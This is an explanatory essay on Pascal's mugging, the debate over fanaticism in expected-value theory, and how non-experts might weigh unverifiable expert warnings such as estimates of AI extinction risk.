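# Pascal's mugging and expected-value reasoning about expert claims that cannot be checked

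## The mugger's offer and the expert's warning

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A stranger with no evidence asks you for a small payment. He promises an enormous but finite reward if you pay, or threatens an enormous but finite harm if you don't. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if you multiply the size of the reward or harm by even a minute probability that he is honest, the result can exceed what he asks for, and a standard rule of rational choice then seems to require you to pay. Most people feel that you should keep your money. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and philosophers have since used it to test the rule. Non-experts face a similar but more realistic choice when specialists warn that something enormous is at stake and they lack the knowledge to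 check the claim directly.

### Expected value and evidence

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Many philosophers call this sum "expected utility," because utility is the number that measures how good an outcome is for the purpose of the decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. You are going for a long walk, and the probability of rain is 0.6. If you take the umbrella, you will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather (utility 5). If you leave it at home, you will be either wet (utility 0) or dry with your hands free (utility 10). Taking it has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has an expected value of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so you should take it.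 The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If they were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would win by 4.4 to 4. A very large promise affects the calculation in the same way, through its size.

The 0.6 might come from updating on a forecast. Suppose that it rains on one day in five at this time of year. Your prior, the probability you give to a claim before considering the new evidence, is then 0.2. A forecaster who predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 15% of dry ones now predicts rain. Her forecast has a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning that the evidence is six times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. To update, you multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, which is a probability of 0.6. The forecast changes the better choice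 from leaving the umbrella at home (8 against 5) to taking it.

This calculation required knowing a lot about the forecaster. The ratio of 6 came from a long record of predictions and outcomes that anyone could count. The mugger has no such record, and an expert who warns of an unprecedented catastrophe cannot have one for that kind of event.

### The wallet

The best-known version of the problem is Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue set in a dark alley. A mugger demands the wallet of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, then realises he has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to come to Pascal's house the next day with double the value of the wallet's contents if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in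 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that repayment has an expected value of twice what Pascal would hand over.

Pascal has a good answer to this. He might grant a 1-in-1,000 chance of receiving the 100 livres of the second offer, but he thinks the man is much less likely to come back with 20,000, and he doubts that a mugger would have so much money. Since the wallet holds 10 livres, his refusal is consistent with maximising expected value as long as the chance of receiving 20,000 is below 1 in 2,000.

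The mugger then removes that answer by claiming to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, whose magic powers, unlike a thief's limited means, let him deliver any finite amount of money or utility he promises. Bostrom's Pascal also has unusually simple values. He counts happy days of life, thinks 2,000 of them twice as good as 1,000, recognises no upper limit, and makes no deduction for risk or delay. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the probability that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal commits to this second figure before he hears the promise, which matters to some of the replies.

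Suppose the 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day, or 1 "Util." A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would then have an expected value of 1 Util, making the trade fair. The mugger instead offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which have an expected value of 100 Utils at the same odds. After subtracting the wallet, Pascal has an expected surplus of 99 Utils, or "nearly 100 Utils" as the mugger puts it. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

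Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson suggest in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the mugger does not even need to speak. There is some probability that any passer-by has the same powers and would reward you just as lavishly, so the calculation seems to favour giving your wallet to people who never asked for it. There is also some probability that a passer-by would repay the gift with many days of misery. They note that once you give weight to every such story, it is hard to see what the total would be. If the mugger's speech matters, it does so as evidence that makes one of these stories slightly more probable than its opposite.

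### An enormous number with a short name

Bostrom's numbers are small enough to express in ordinary words. Yudkowsky's earlier version uses a threat instead of a promise, and a number far too large for ordinary words. Someone demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from "outside the Matrix," meaning outside the computer simulation in which we supposedly live, to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

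The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 (on a keyboard people often type 3^^^^3). One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Each further arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3↑↑3 is a tower of three threes, 3 to the power (3 to the power 3). That is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 storeys high. A tower of only four storeys is already a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. Writing out the whole of 3↑↑↑3 would take vastly more material than there are atoms in the known universe, of which there are roughly 10⁸⁰.
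- For 3↑↑↑↑3, begin a list with the number 3, and let each new entry be a tower of threes as high as the previous entry. The third entry is 3↑↑↑3. Carry on until the list has 3↑↑↑3 entries, and the last of them is 3↑↑↑↑3.

A natural reply is that such an enormous claim must be extremely improbable. Yudkowsky tested this reply against a formal version of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations deserve more belief. This version measures an object's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it, as Marcus Hutter explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007). The phrase "the string of one million ones" fully describes a million-digit string, but a random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has K bits, a complexity prior gives the hypothesis a probability of roughly 2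 to the power −K, so each additional bit halves the probability.

On this measure 3↑↑↑↑3 is a simple number, because the three steps above are nearly a short program for computing it. Even if each extra arrow adds ten bits to the description, going from three arrows to four divides the prior by only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while it multiplies the number of victims by a factor too large to write down in digits. A fifth arrow divides the prior by another 1,024 and multiplies the number of victims by a far larger factor still. The complexity prior does shrink as the threat grows, but far too slowly to offset the growth in the number of victims.

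Yudkowsky concedes that the magic is more complicated than it sounds. You have to suppose that our world is a computation, that it runs inside an environment able to simulate arbitrarily large finite computers, and that the mugger can communicate with an operator outside. These assumptions make the story's prior probability exponentially smaller than the few English words suggest, but still nowhere near small enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3. If you multiply 3↑↑↑↑3 by a number written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, the result is still, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

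The complexity prior has two well-known problems, which Sven Neth (2022) takes as his starting point in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. It depends on which universal computer you use to measure the programs, and no program can compute it. The first problem is little help to the victim, because changing the computer alters an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, as Hutter notes, and the mugger can outweigh any fixed factor by adding another arrow. The second is a fair reason to doubt that anybody reasons this way, and Neth argues that the usual remedy, a computable approximation, brings back the dependence on the choice of computer. But large stakes also cause trouble for a broad class of other priors. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that under these priors expected values have no definite sum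 when utility has no bound.

Yudkowsky would not pay. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars," he writes, but he offers no solution. He was worried about machines rather than people, who laugh off the threat and may never need to know why. An AI built to calculate expected values from something like a complexity prior would act on the result, so a philosopher's joke could influence its decisions more than the fate of the Earth.

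### Why this is not Pascal's wager

Both stories take their name from Pascal's wager, the argument that you should wager for God because the prize is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs it with three premises: wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility; you ought to give God's existence a probability above zero; and you ought to maximise expected value. Infinity times any positive probability is infinity, so it makes no difference how small the probability is.

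The infinite reward gives the wager its strength, but it also creates many problems. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. So does going out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway. Rival gods who offer infinite rewards are just as hard to rank, and Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Many decision theorists would object before reaching these problems, since the classical formulations of decision theory exclude infinite utilities.

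These escapes fail when the prize is finite. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over his wallet, his expected surplus is about 50 Utils instead of 99, so the rule clearly favors handing it over. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal confesses to doubts about the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite." Hájek and Jackson observe that defenders of the original wager could also replace the infinite reward with a finite one. The wager has only finitely many readers, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade even the reader who holds it.

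Yudkowsky adds that finite stakes are much harder to cancel. It is easy to argue that infinite rewards from different gods cancel, because the infinities are all the same size. Finite threats cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Some of his readers thought they might, since for all you know the mugger will kill the people because you paid. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance, and that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake even the slightest tendency to do so is enough to decide the question. A third doubted that statistics about people apply to the mugger, who either is not an ordinary person or is telling an outrageous lie for profit. They disagree about a likelihood ratio very close to 1, and nobody has data on it.

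One reply to Pascal's wager also works against the mugger. A strict atheist who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero is immune to the wager, because zero times any payoff is zero. The same reasoning protects a listener who gives the mugger's story a probability of exactly zero.

### The same calculation with an expert

The two muggings have a common form. Let p be the probability, as you see it, that paying will secure the promised good or prevent the threatened harm. Let V be the value at stake and c the cost of paying. By the expected-value rule you should pay if

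p × V > c.

The speaker chooses V, and you choose p without being able to check the claim. For any positive p you choose, the speaker can name a V greater than c/p.

An expert's warning can take the place of the mugger's offer. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. He doesn't claim that the number is precise, but uses it to convey that several of the most fundamental disputes about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and concludes that now is the time to pause AI development.

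Most of his readers cannot retrace the reasoning behind such a figure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes from a similar position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were so high and he did not know how alarmed he ought to be, not because he was an expert or especially alarmed. Like the mugger, he multiplies a small probability by a very large stake. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, one thousandth of the world's population.

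Irving's 50% and Gowers's 0.1% are different kinds of probability. Irving's is a baseline risk, the probability that a catastrophe happens if you do nothing. Gowers's is a difference-making probability, the probability that an action changes whether the catastrophe happens. The p in the formula is a difference-making probability, and Gowers introduces his value for it with an "if." Even if the baseline risk is high, a given person's money or career might make no difference.

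The expert's warning and the mugger's offer also rest on different kinds of evidence. The mugger's evidence is a pale face, dark eyes and black clothes, which any liar could supply. An expert has arguments, which other specialists can attack in public even if you cannot. Gowers had relied on what he calls "layer-1" objections (the ones that occur to everybody first), but found on reading further that people in the field had standard answers to them. It is hard for a non-expert to put a likelihood ratio on this evidence. The warning counts as evidence to the extent that specialists would be less likely to give it if the danger were not real, so if they would give it either way, it should not change your estimate of the danger.

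Unlike the mugger, who leaves for the Seventh Dimension and will never be found again, Irving signs his name and has colleagues whose good opinion he could lose. Reputation is a weaker check than usual here, though, because if Irving is right that events will not settle the disputes until it is too late, they will not expose a mistaken expert in time either.

A lying mugger loses nothing by adding a zero, or one of Knuth's up-arrows, to the stake he claims. An expert who exaggerates may gain attention and funding but risks his reputation, and the number of people alive limits the stake he can claim. Counting everyone who might live in the future allows far larger stakes and makes the argument more like the mugger's. Deliberate lying is probably a smaller worry with experts than sincere error, which a whole field can share.

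The mugger's offer and the expert's warning also differ in the size of the probability involved. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), points out that we routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. It contrasts these with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a payoff of 10⁴⁰, which few people would treat as equivalent to a certain 10²⁰, although the expected value is the same. Bostrom's Pascal acts on a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Gowers's supposed 0.1% is ten trillion times larger, and equals the chance that Pascal first gave an ordinary thief of keeping his word. But if an expert assigns a risk a large probability, it doesn't automatically follow that you should. In a 2010 dispute over the Singularity Institute, an organisation that sought donations to reduce the danger from AI, critics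 complained less that the probability was small than that they could not check it.

### Two questions

That complaint is about how much to believe a claim you have not checked. How to act on a very small probability once you have it is a separate question. The mugging combines the two questions because Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is both tiny and arbitrary.

Hájek and Jackson discuss a case, taken from the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek, that separates the small probability from the reliance on the mugger's word. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and will release it, in exchange for your wallet, if it snows in Los Angeles next week. The chance of snow is minute, but it is based on weather records rather than the warlord's word. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than paying the mugger. If that reaction is sound, the small probability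 cannot be the only thing wrong with the mugging. With the expert's warning, most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether to share Irving's confidence. A non-expert with even a tenth of that confidence would face a baseline risk of 5%, which is not negligible.

The main positions answer one or both of these questions:

- Follow expected value wherever it leads. Defenders of this position accept fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some sufficiently great good at any probability above zero, however small.
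- Believe bigger promises less. One proposal is a leverage penalty, which reduces the prior of a claim in proportion to how many others it says you alone can affect.
- Change what goes into the sum, either with bounded utility (a scale with a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass) or with probability discounting (treating probabilities below some threshold as if they were zero).
- Let claims that you cannot check barely move you from your prior, however much they say is at stake.
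- Practise deference, which means adopting an expert's belief because the expert holds it, without judging the arguments yourself.

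## The case for following expected value even at tiny probabilities

Few philosophers who accept fanaticism like it. Most accept it because the expected-value rule requires it, and others reject the rule because it requires fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Its premises are much weaker than the expected-value rule, so people who doubt the rule still have to answer the argument.

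### Dyson's Wager

In his opening case, you have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets where malaria is common, and your money will certainly prevent one death. The second researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that such computation could go on forever if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. There is a tiny probability that your donation will make the difference in bringing about infinitely many blissful lives running on positronium.

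The expected-value rule favours the research even if its probability of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, when choosing it would almost certainly mean letting someone die for nothing. The rule would still favour the research if the bednets saved a billion people. The payoff doesn't have to be infinite, because a large enough finite number of lives gives the same result. Wilkinson therefore defines fanaticism with finite stakes, as the view that for any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better than the sure good.

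He measures these goods by their moral value, which for most of the paper he takes to be the total value of all the lives in an outcome. On that view, the billionth life saved adds as much value as the first.

The most common objection to following expected value at tiny probabilities is that it is absurd. Wilkinson shares this reaction but distrusts it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These studies are a good reason not to treat the intuition as decisive, but they show people neglecting risks that they clearly should take seriously. It doesn't follow that neglecting a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is the same mistake.

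The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once. The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it pays off in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to win at such odds. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when only your own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take long-odds gambles, some will pay off. His reply works best for independent gambles. Donations to positronium computing research are not independent, because they all fail if the universe has the wrong structure for it.

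### Fifty thousand trades

The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades that each seem worth making. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

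| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹,⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

An hour later you have made 50,000 trades, and you die that night. If each ticket was better than the one before, then the last ticket was better than the first, by transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C). You could start with any sure good and continue to any probability above zero, so the argument leads to fanaticism.

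Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so all of them are worth making under the expected-value rule. Even without that rule, the argument works if we accept transitivity and a premise that Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs: some large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight reduction in its probability. Someone strongly averse to risk can accept this premise.

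Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, which is their name for what is nearly the same view as fanaticism.
- Timidity, which means that at some point you refuse to accept a slightly lower probability in exchange for a larger prize, however much larger it is.
- Non-transitivity, which means that a series of improvements can leave you with something no better than you started with.

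They don't say which to choose. They leave non-transitivity to others, notably the philosopher Larry Temkin, and examine what the other two would cost.

An example from Beckstead and Thomas makes timidity look harder to accept than it might at first. Timidity seems to mean only that you stop trading at some point, and Wilkinson admits that denying Minimal Trade-Offs might seem a minor drawback. In the example, a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to exchange this for a 9.9% chance of saving more lives, however many. The machine is then altered in small steps. After the first step, it saves 10,000 lives when activated, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. After the second, it saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 steps, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if it malfunctions, so the chance that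 it saves anyone is 9.9%.

Each step multiplies the payoff by ten with a probability of 9.9%, but loses one life with a probability of 0.1%. Anyone who refuses the original exchange has to reject at least one of these steps or give up transitivity. This argument is more persuasive than the devil's trades because no step involves a tiny probability, and the loss at each step is a single life.

### The same gamble on a larger scale

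Wilkinson next argues that people who stop trading face a dilemma. Suppose you would not give up 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, however large. Would you give up one life for such a chance if the number were large enough?

Suppose that, for some large number N, you prefer a one-in-a-million chance of N lives to one life for certain, but prefer 1,000 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 × N. Your ranking then depends on the scale of the choice, although the probabilities and the ratio between the prizes are the same. Such a reversal is reasonable with apples, because your thousandth apple is worth less to you than your first. Wilkinson thinks it makes no sense with lives, if each adds the same value however many others there are.

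Suppose instead that you would not give up even the smallest sure good for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. Consider a series of closely spaced probabilities from certainty down to one in a million. If some larger prize could make up for each step down, you could get from the sure good to the one-in-a-million chance by a series of improvements, as with the devil's tickets. So however closely the probabilities are spaced, there must be two neighbouring ones where no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. You would have to treat a chance of saving trillions of people as no better than a chance of some trivial benefit that is a billionth of a percentage point more likely, a difference too small for anyone to estimate.

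The second outcome is hard to defend, but the first will not worry everyone. A person who accepts bounded utility already believes that the weight we give to very large stakes should grow more slowly than the stakes themselves, so she can fairly reply that Wilkinson has described her view without refuting it.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about events you cannot affect. Philosophers have long used a version of it against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives count towards the average. It seems absurd that you should need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a child.

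People who reject fanaticism can run into the same problem. This is clearest if there is a ceiling on how good the world can be. If ancient Egypt went splendidly, the world is closer to the ceiling and whatever you do now adds less, so the history of Egypt can change how you should rank today's gambles. You can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options never changes their ranking. But your uncertainty about how Egypt went can still affect the ranking.

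To see how, you need one more principle, stochastic dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives you at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value and a higher probability of reaching some level. Almost no decision theorist denies this. Wilkinson's critic Jeffrey Russell uses the principle in a construction in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), which can be adapted to small numbers. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. A distant place may also contain people living good lives. It has none if your gamble would win, and between 1 and 10, each number equally likely, if it would lose. Counting everyone, the totals are as follows.

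| Total lives | Probability if you save one for certain | Probability if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better by stochastic dominance. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 people, and for any smaller probability with a correspondingly larger prize. If people you cannot affect should make no difference to your choice, the gamble is also better when they are left out, which again implies fanaticism.

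In this example, the distant lives depend on whether your gamble would win, whereas events in ancient Egypt presumably don't. In Wilkinson's version, the background is independent of the gamble. A graph of how much value the past might have contained could have a single, very broad hump. Saving one life for certain moves the hump one life to the right, which hardly changes the probability of reaching any given total if the hump is broad enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast prize lets one in a million of the cases that would otherwise have fallen short reach that total, which can be a bigger improvement. For the gamble to do better at every total, the hump must also tail off slowly towards the low end. Curves called Cauchy distributions have this shape, and one with a scale of a million lives is broad enough when the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million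 chance of the prize.

Such uncertainty may be realistic. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whom Wilkinson cites, argued that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is broad enough to have this effect at probabilities of one in a billion, and probably at much lower ones. If so, stochastic dominance alone will often favour gambles that look fanatical, and rejecting fanaticism would let you avoid fewer of them than you hoped.

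Wilkinson's Indology objection uses the same mathematics to argue that rejecting fanaticism leads to inconsistency. Suppose you are uncertain how much value the Indus Valley civilisation contained, since archaeologists know less about it than about its contemporary, ancient Egypt. That uncertainty makes the gamble better than the sure thing by stochastic dominance. But you could spend years on research until you knew the exact value, which would add the same fixed amount to both options. If you reject fanaticism but accept Background Independence, you would then conclude that the gamble was no better. You know before starting the research that you would reach this conclusion, yet you cannot adopt it until you finish. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

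### When the prizes have no limit

Russell is not persuaded, because fanatics violate the general principles behind these arguments too. One such principle is separability, which means that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background is uncertain. Zachary Goodsell applied an earlier proof by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to population ethics and showed that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when only the number of happy lives matters and that number has no limit.

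The proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. You create 2 happy lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 if it happens on the third, and so on. A separate coin decides whether you play. In option A, you play on heads and create no lives on tails. In option B, you play on tails and create no lives on heads. The two options give the same probabilities of the same results, so they are equally good.

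Suppose next that the same coins determine the population of a distant galaxy, which contains as many lives as option A would create. If you choose A, the total is zero with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. If you choose B, the game takes place either here or in the distant galaxy, so the total is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The only difference is that B gives a 1/2 chance of 2 lives, while A gives a 1/2 chance of zero. Adding the same background population to two equally good options has therefore made B better.

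The Indology objection relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another no matter what you learned, then it is not better now. This principle runs into similar trouble. Imagine two independent St Petersburg games, and add one life to every prize in the second. The second game is better by stochastic dominance. But a follower of expected value thinks an unplayed game is better than any finite number of lives, so whatever number the second game produces, she will wish she had chosen the first. For any other fanatic, you could find prizes that grow fast enough to have the same effect. So fanatics also have rankings that they know they would abandon if they learned more.

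Beckstead and Thomas describe another problem with fanaticism. If some finite prize at a given probability is better than a sure good, then an infinite prize at that probability must be better too. A fanatic should therefore prefer any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good. This brings back Pascal's wager and the problem of rival gods, which the mugger's finite offer had seemed to avoid.

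Russell calls the situation "unstable" because the general principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of them support it. He doesn't know which side is right. He points out that people who accept bounded utility can keep the unrestricted principle about learning more, but they must then give up Background Independence or the assumption that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another.

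In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024), Wilkinson concedes that separability is false as a general principle. He replaces it with a narrower one that applies only when the background is independent of your options, meaning that the result of one gives you no information about the other. The narrower principle does not apply to Goodsell's proof, because the galaxy there always matches option A. Ancient Egypt is independent of today's gambles, so the argument with the broad hump still works. Wilkinson knows of no contradiction that follows from the narrower principle.

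He still needs a reason to accept the narrower principle besides the fact that it saves his argument. His reason starts from cases in which any answer to some question would leave you with the same two options, with every outcome shifted up or down by the same amount. If the first option would be better whatever the answer, he says, then it is better now. Learning about the Indus Valley shifts the outcomes in this way, because any discovery adds a fixed amount of value to both options, whereas learning the result of a St Petersburg game replaces one of the two gambles with a known prize.

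This is a real difference between the cases, and it makes the restriction look less ad hoc. But much of the Egyptology objection's appeal came from the simple thought that things you cannot affect should never matter, and Wilkinson has had to give that up. He also points out that the narrower principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies nearly every ranking that the expected-value rule gives, including those at ordinary probabilities. If you would rather save 10 people for certain than toss a coin to save either 21 or nobody, you have to reject the principle. Many people who are comfortable being risk-averse will think that a good reason to reject it.

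In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) argues that a complete ban on giving up sure goods for tiny probabilities of vastly greater ones conflicts with three plausible principles: rankings contain no cycles, a minimal form of dominance holds, and for any outcome there is a better one and a worse one. But he finds that an argument for even a weak version of fanaticism needs much more contentious premises, and he recommends an intermediate position to people who find fanaticism counterintuitive. That verdict seems about right for the whole debate, because Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks, but the St Petersburg cases make it doubtful that accepting it is any better.

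### What a fanatic owes the mugger

Even if Wilkinson is right, it doesn't follow that you should hand over your wallet. Fanaticism is a view about how to rank options once you have their probabilities. It implies that for any fixed probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. But the mugger also needs your probability that he'll keep his promise to stay fixed, or at least not to fall too quickly, as he raises his offer.

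Bostrom's Pascal settles on a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion before he hears the promise, so the mugger can name a number large enough to make the offer worth accepting. Suppose Pascal had instead given a promise of N happy days a probability of 1 in 2N. The offer would then have been worth half a day whatever number the mugger named, which is less than the one day that the wallet is worth. Pascal could have kept his money without giving up fanaticism. Wilkinson's arguments don't address whether the evidence would have justified letting his probability fall that fast.

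A fanatic also has to consider what else the money could do. The definition of fanaticism compares a gamble with a sure good, but Pascal has other options. He could give the money to positronium research, or to any other long shot with an enormous prize. If one of these has a higher expected value than the mugger's offer, the expected-value rule requires him to refuse the mugger. This does little to reconcile the rule with common sense, because the rule would still favor a long shot.

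Wilkinson's defence fits some muggings better than others. Bostrom's Pascal is thinking of happy days in his own life, and Wilkinson concedes that the objection from living only once has some force in such cases. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens other people, so the defence applies more directly to that case. Wilkinson defends a claim about which option is better. Beckstead and Thomas are inclined to think that you should often choose the better option, but they don't commit to the view that you always should.

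The same limits apply when the speaker is an expert. In a plain-language *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, Riley Harris compares lobbying governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals, which has only a tiny probability of preventing the worst kind of nuclear war, with providing medicine for neglected tropical diseases, which is almost certain to help someone. Harris thinks Wilkinson's arguments strengthen the case for the lobbying if its potential impact is large enough. If the arguments succeed, a non-expert cannot reject such a project merely because it will probably achieve nothing, but she still has to decide what probability to give the specialists' claim that it might work.

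## The view that bigger promises deserve less belief

An obvious reply to the mugger is that the probability of him keeping his promise should fall as the promise grows. A liar who expects you to multiply the payoff by its probability has a reason to name a large number, so a large number is some evidence that he is lying. But the reply works only if the probability falls fast enough to offset the larger payoff, and it is hard to explain why it should.

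### How fast the probability must fall

Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the mugger will deliver 1,000 happy days. The offer has an expected value of a tenth of a day, so he refuses. The mugger then raises the offer to a million days, and later a billion. The table shows the expected value of each offer, in days, for three ways Pascal's probability might change with the promised value V.

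| Days promised (V) | Probability stays at 1 in 10,000 | Probability falls as 1/V | Probability falls as 1/V² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

If the probability stays fixed, the mugger can always make the offer worth accepting by promising more. If it falls as 1/V, the size of the promise doesn't change the offer's expected value. Pascal should then refuse all three offers, but if he had started with a 1 in 500 chance of getting the 1,000 days, each offer would have been worth two days and he should have accepted any of them. If the probability falls as 1/V², promising more makes the offer worse, so the mugger does best with a modest promise.

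A larger promise has a higher expected value unless its probability falls at least as fast as 1/V, where V is the value promised. If the probability falls as one over the square root of V, a promise a million times larger is a thousand times less probable, but its expected value is still a thousand times higher.

Elections are a familiar case where the probability of making a difference falls about as fast as the number of people affected grows. In a close election with N voters, the chance that your vote decides the result is very roughly 1 in N, and the result affects roughly N people. The expected benefit of voting is then about the same in a small country as in a large one. The chance falls with N because you share the decision with the other voters. The mugger's victim also needs a reason to think that the probability of the mugger keeping a promise falls as fast as the promise grows.

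### Two reasons that fail

A complexity prior gives some protection, and Yudkowsky worked out how much in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). His mugger is a "Matrix Lord" who claims to run our simulated world and offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. Because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the prior offsets that number only if the shortest description of the mugger's story is more than 332 bits long, which it may well be.

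But then the mugger offers to save a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To offset a promise that large, the description would need to be on the order of a googol bits long, or 10²⁰ times as many bits as there are atoms in the observable universe, yet changing "googol" to "googolplex" barely lengthens it. Bostrom's mugger promises too little to raise this problem, because he offers 10¹⁸ happy days and Yudkowsky would willingly put the probability that a stranger is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10¹⁸.

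One shortcut relies on the fact that probabilities sum to one. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the probability f(N) that giving a stranger $1,000 will save exactly N beings. Suppose f never rises as N grows. Then every number from 1 to N is at least as probable as N, and since these N probabilities can't add up to more than one, f(N) is at most 1/N. For very large N, it must be smaller still.

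Hearing the stranger's request raises this probability, but only by a limited amount. At a philosophy event, where perhaps one stranger in a hundred would try the trick, the request can multiply the probability by at most 100. Even if only one person in the world had ever thought of it, the factor would be a few billion, which is still tiny compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

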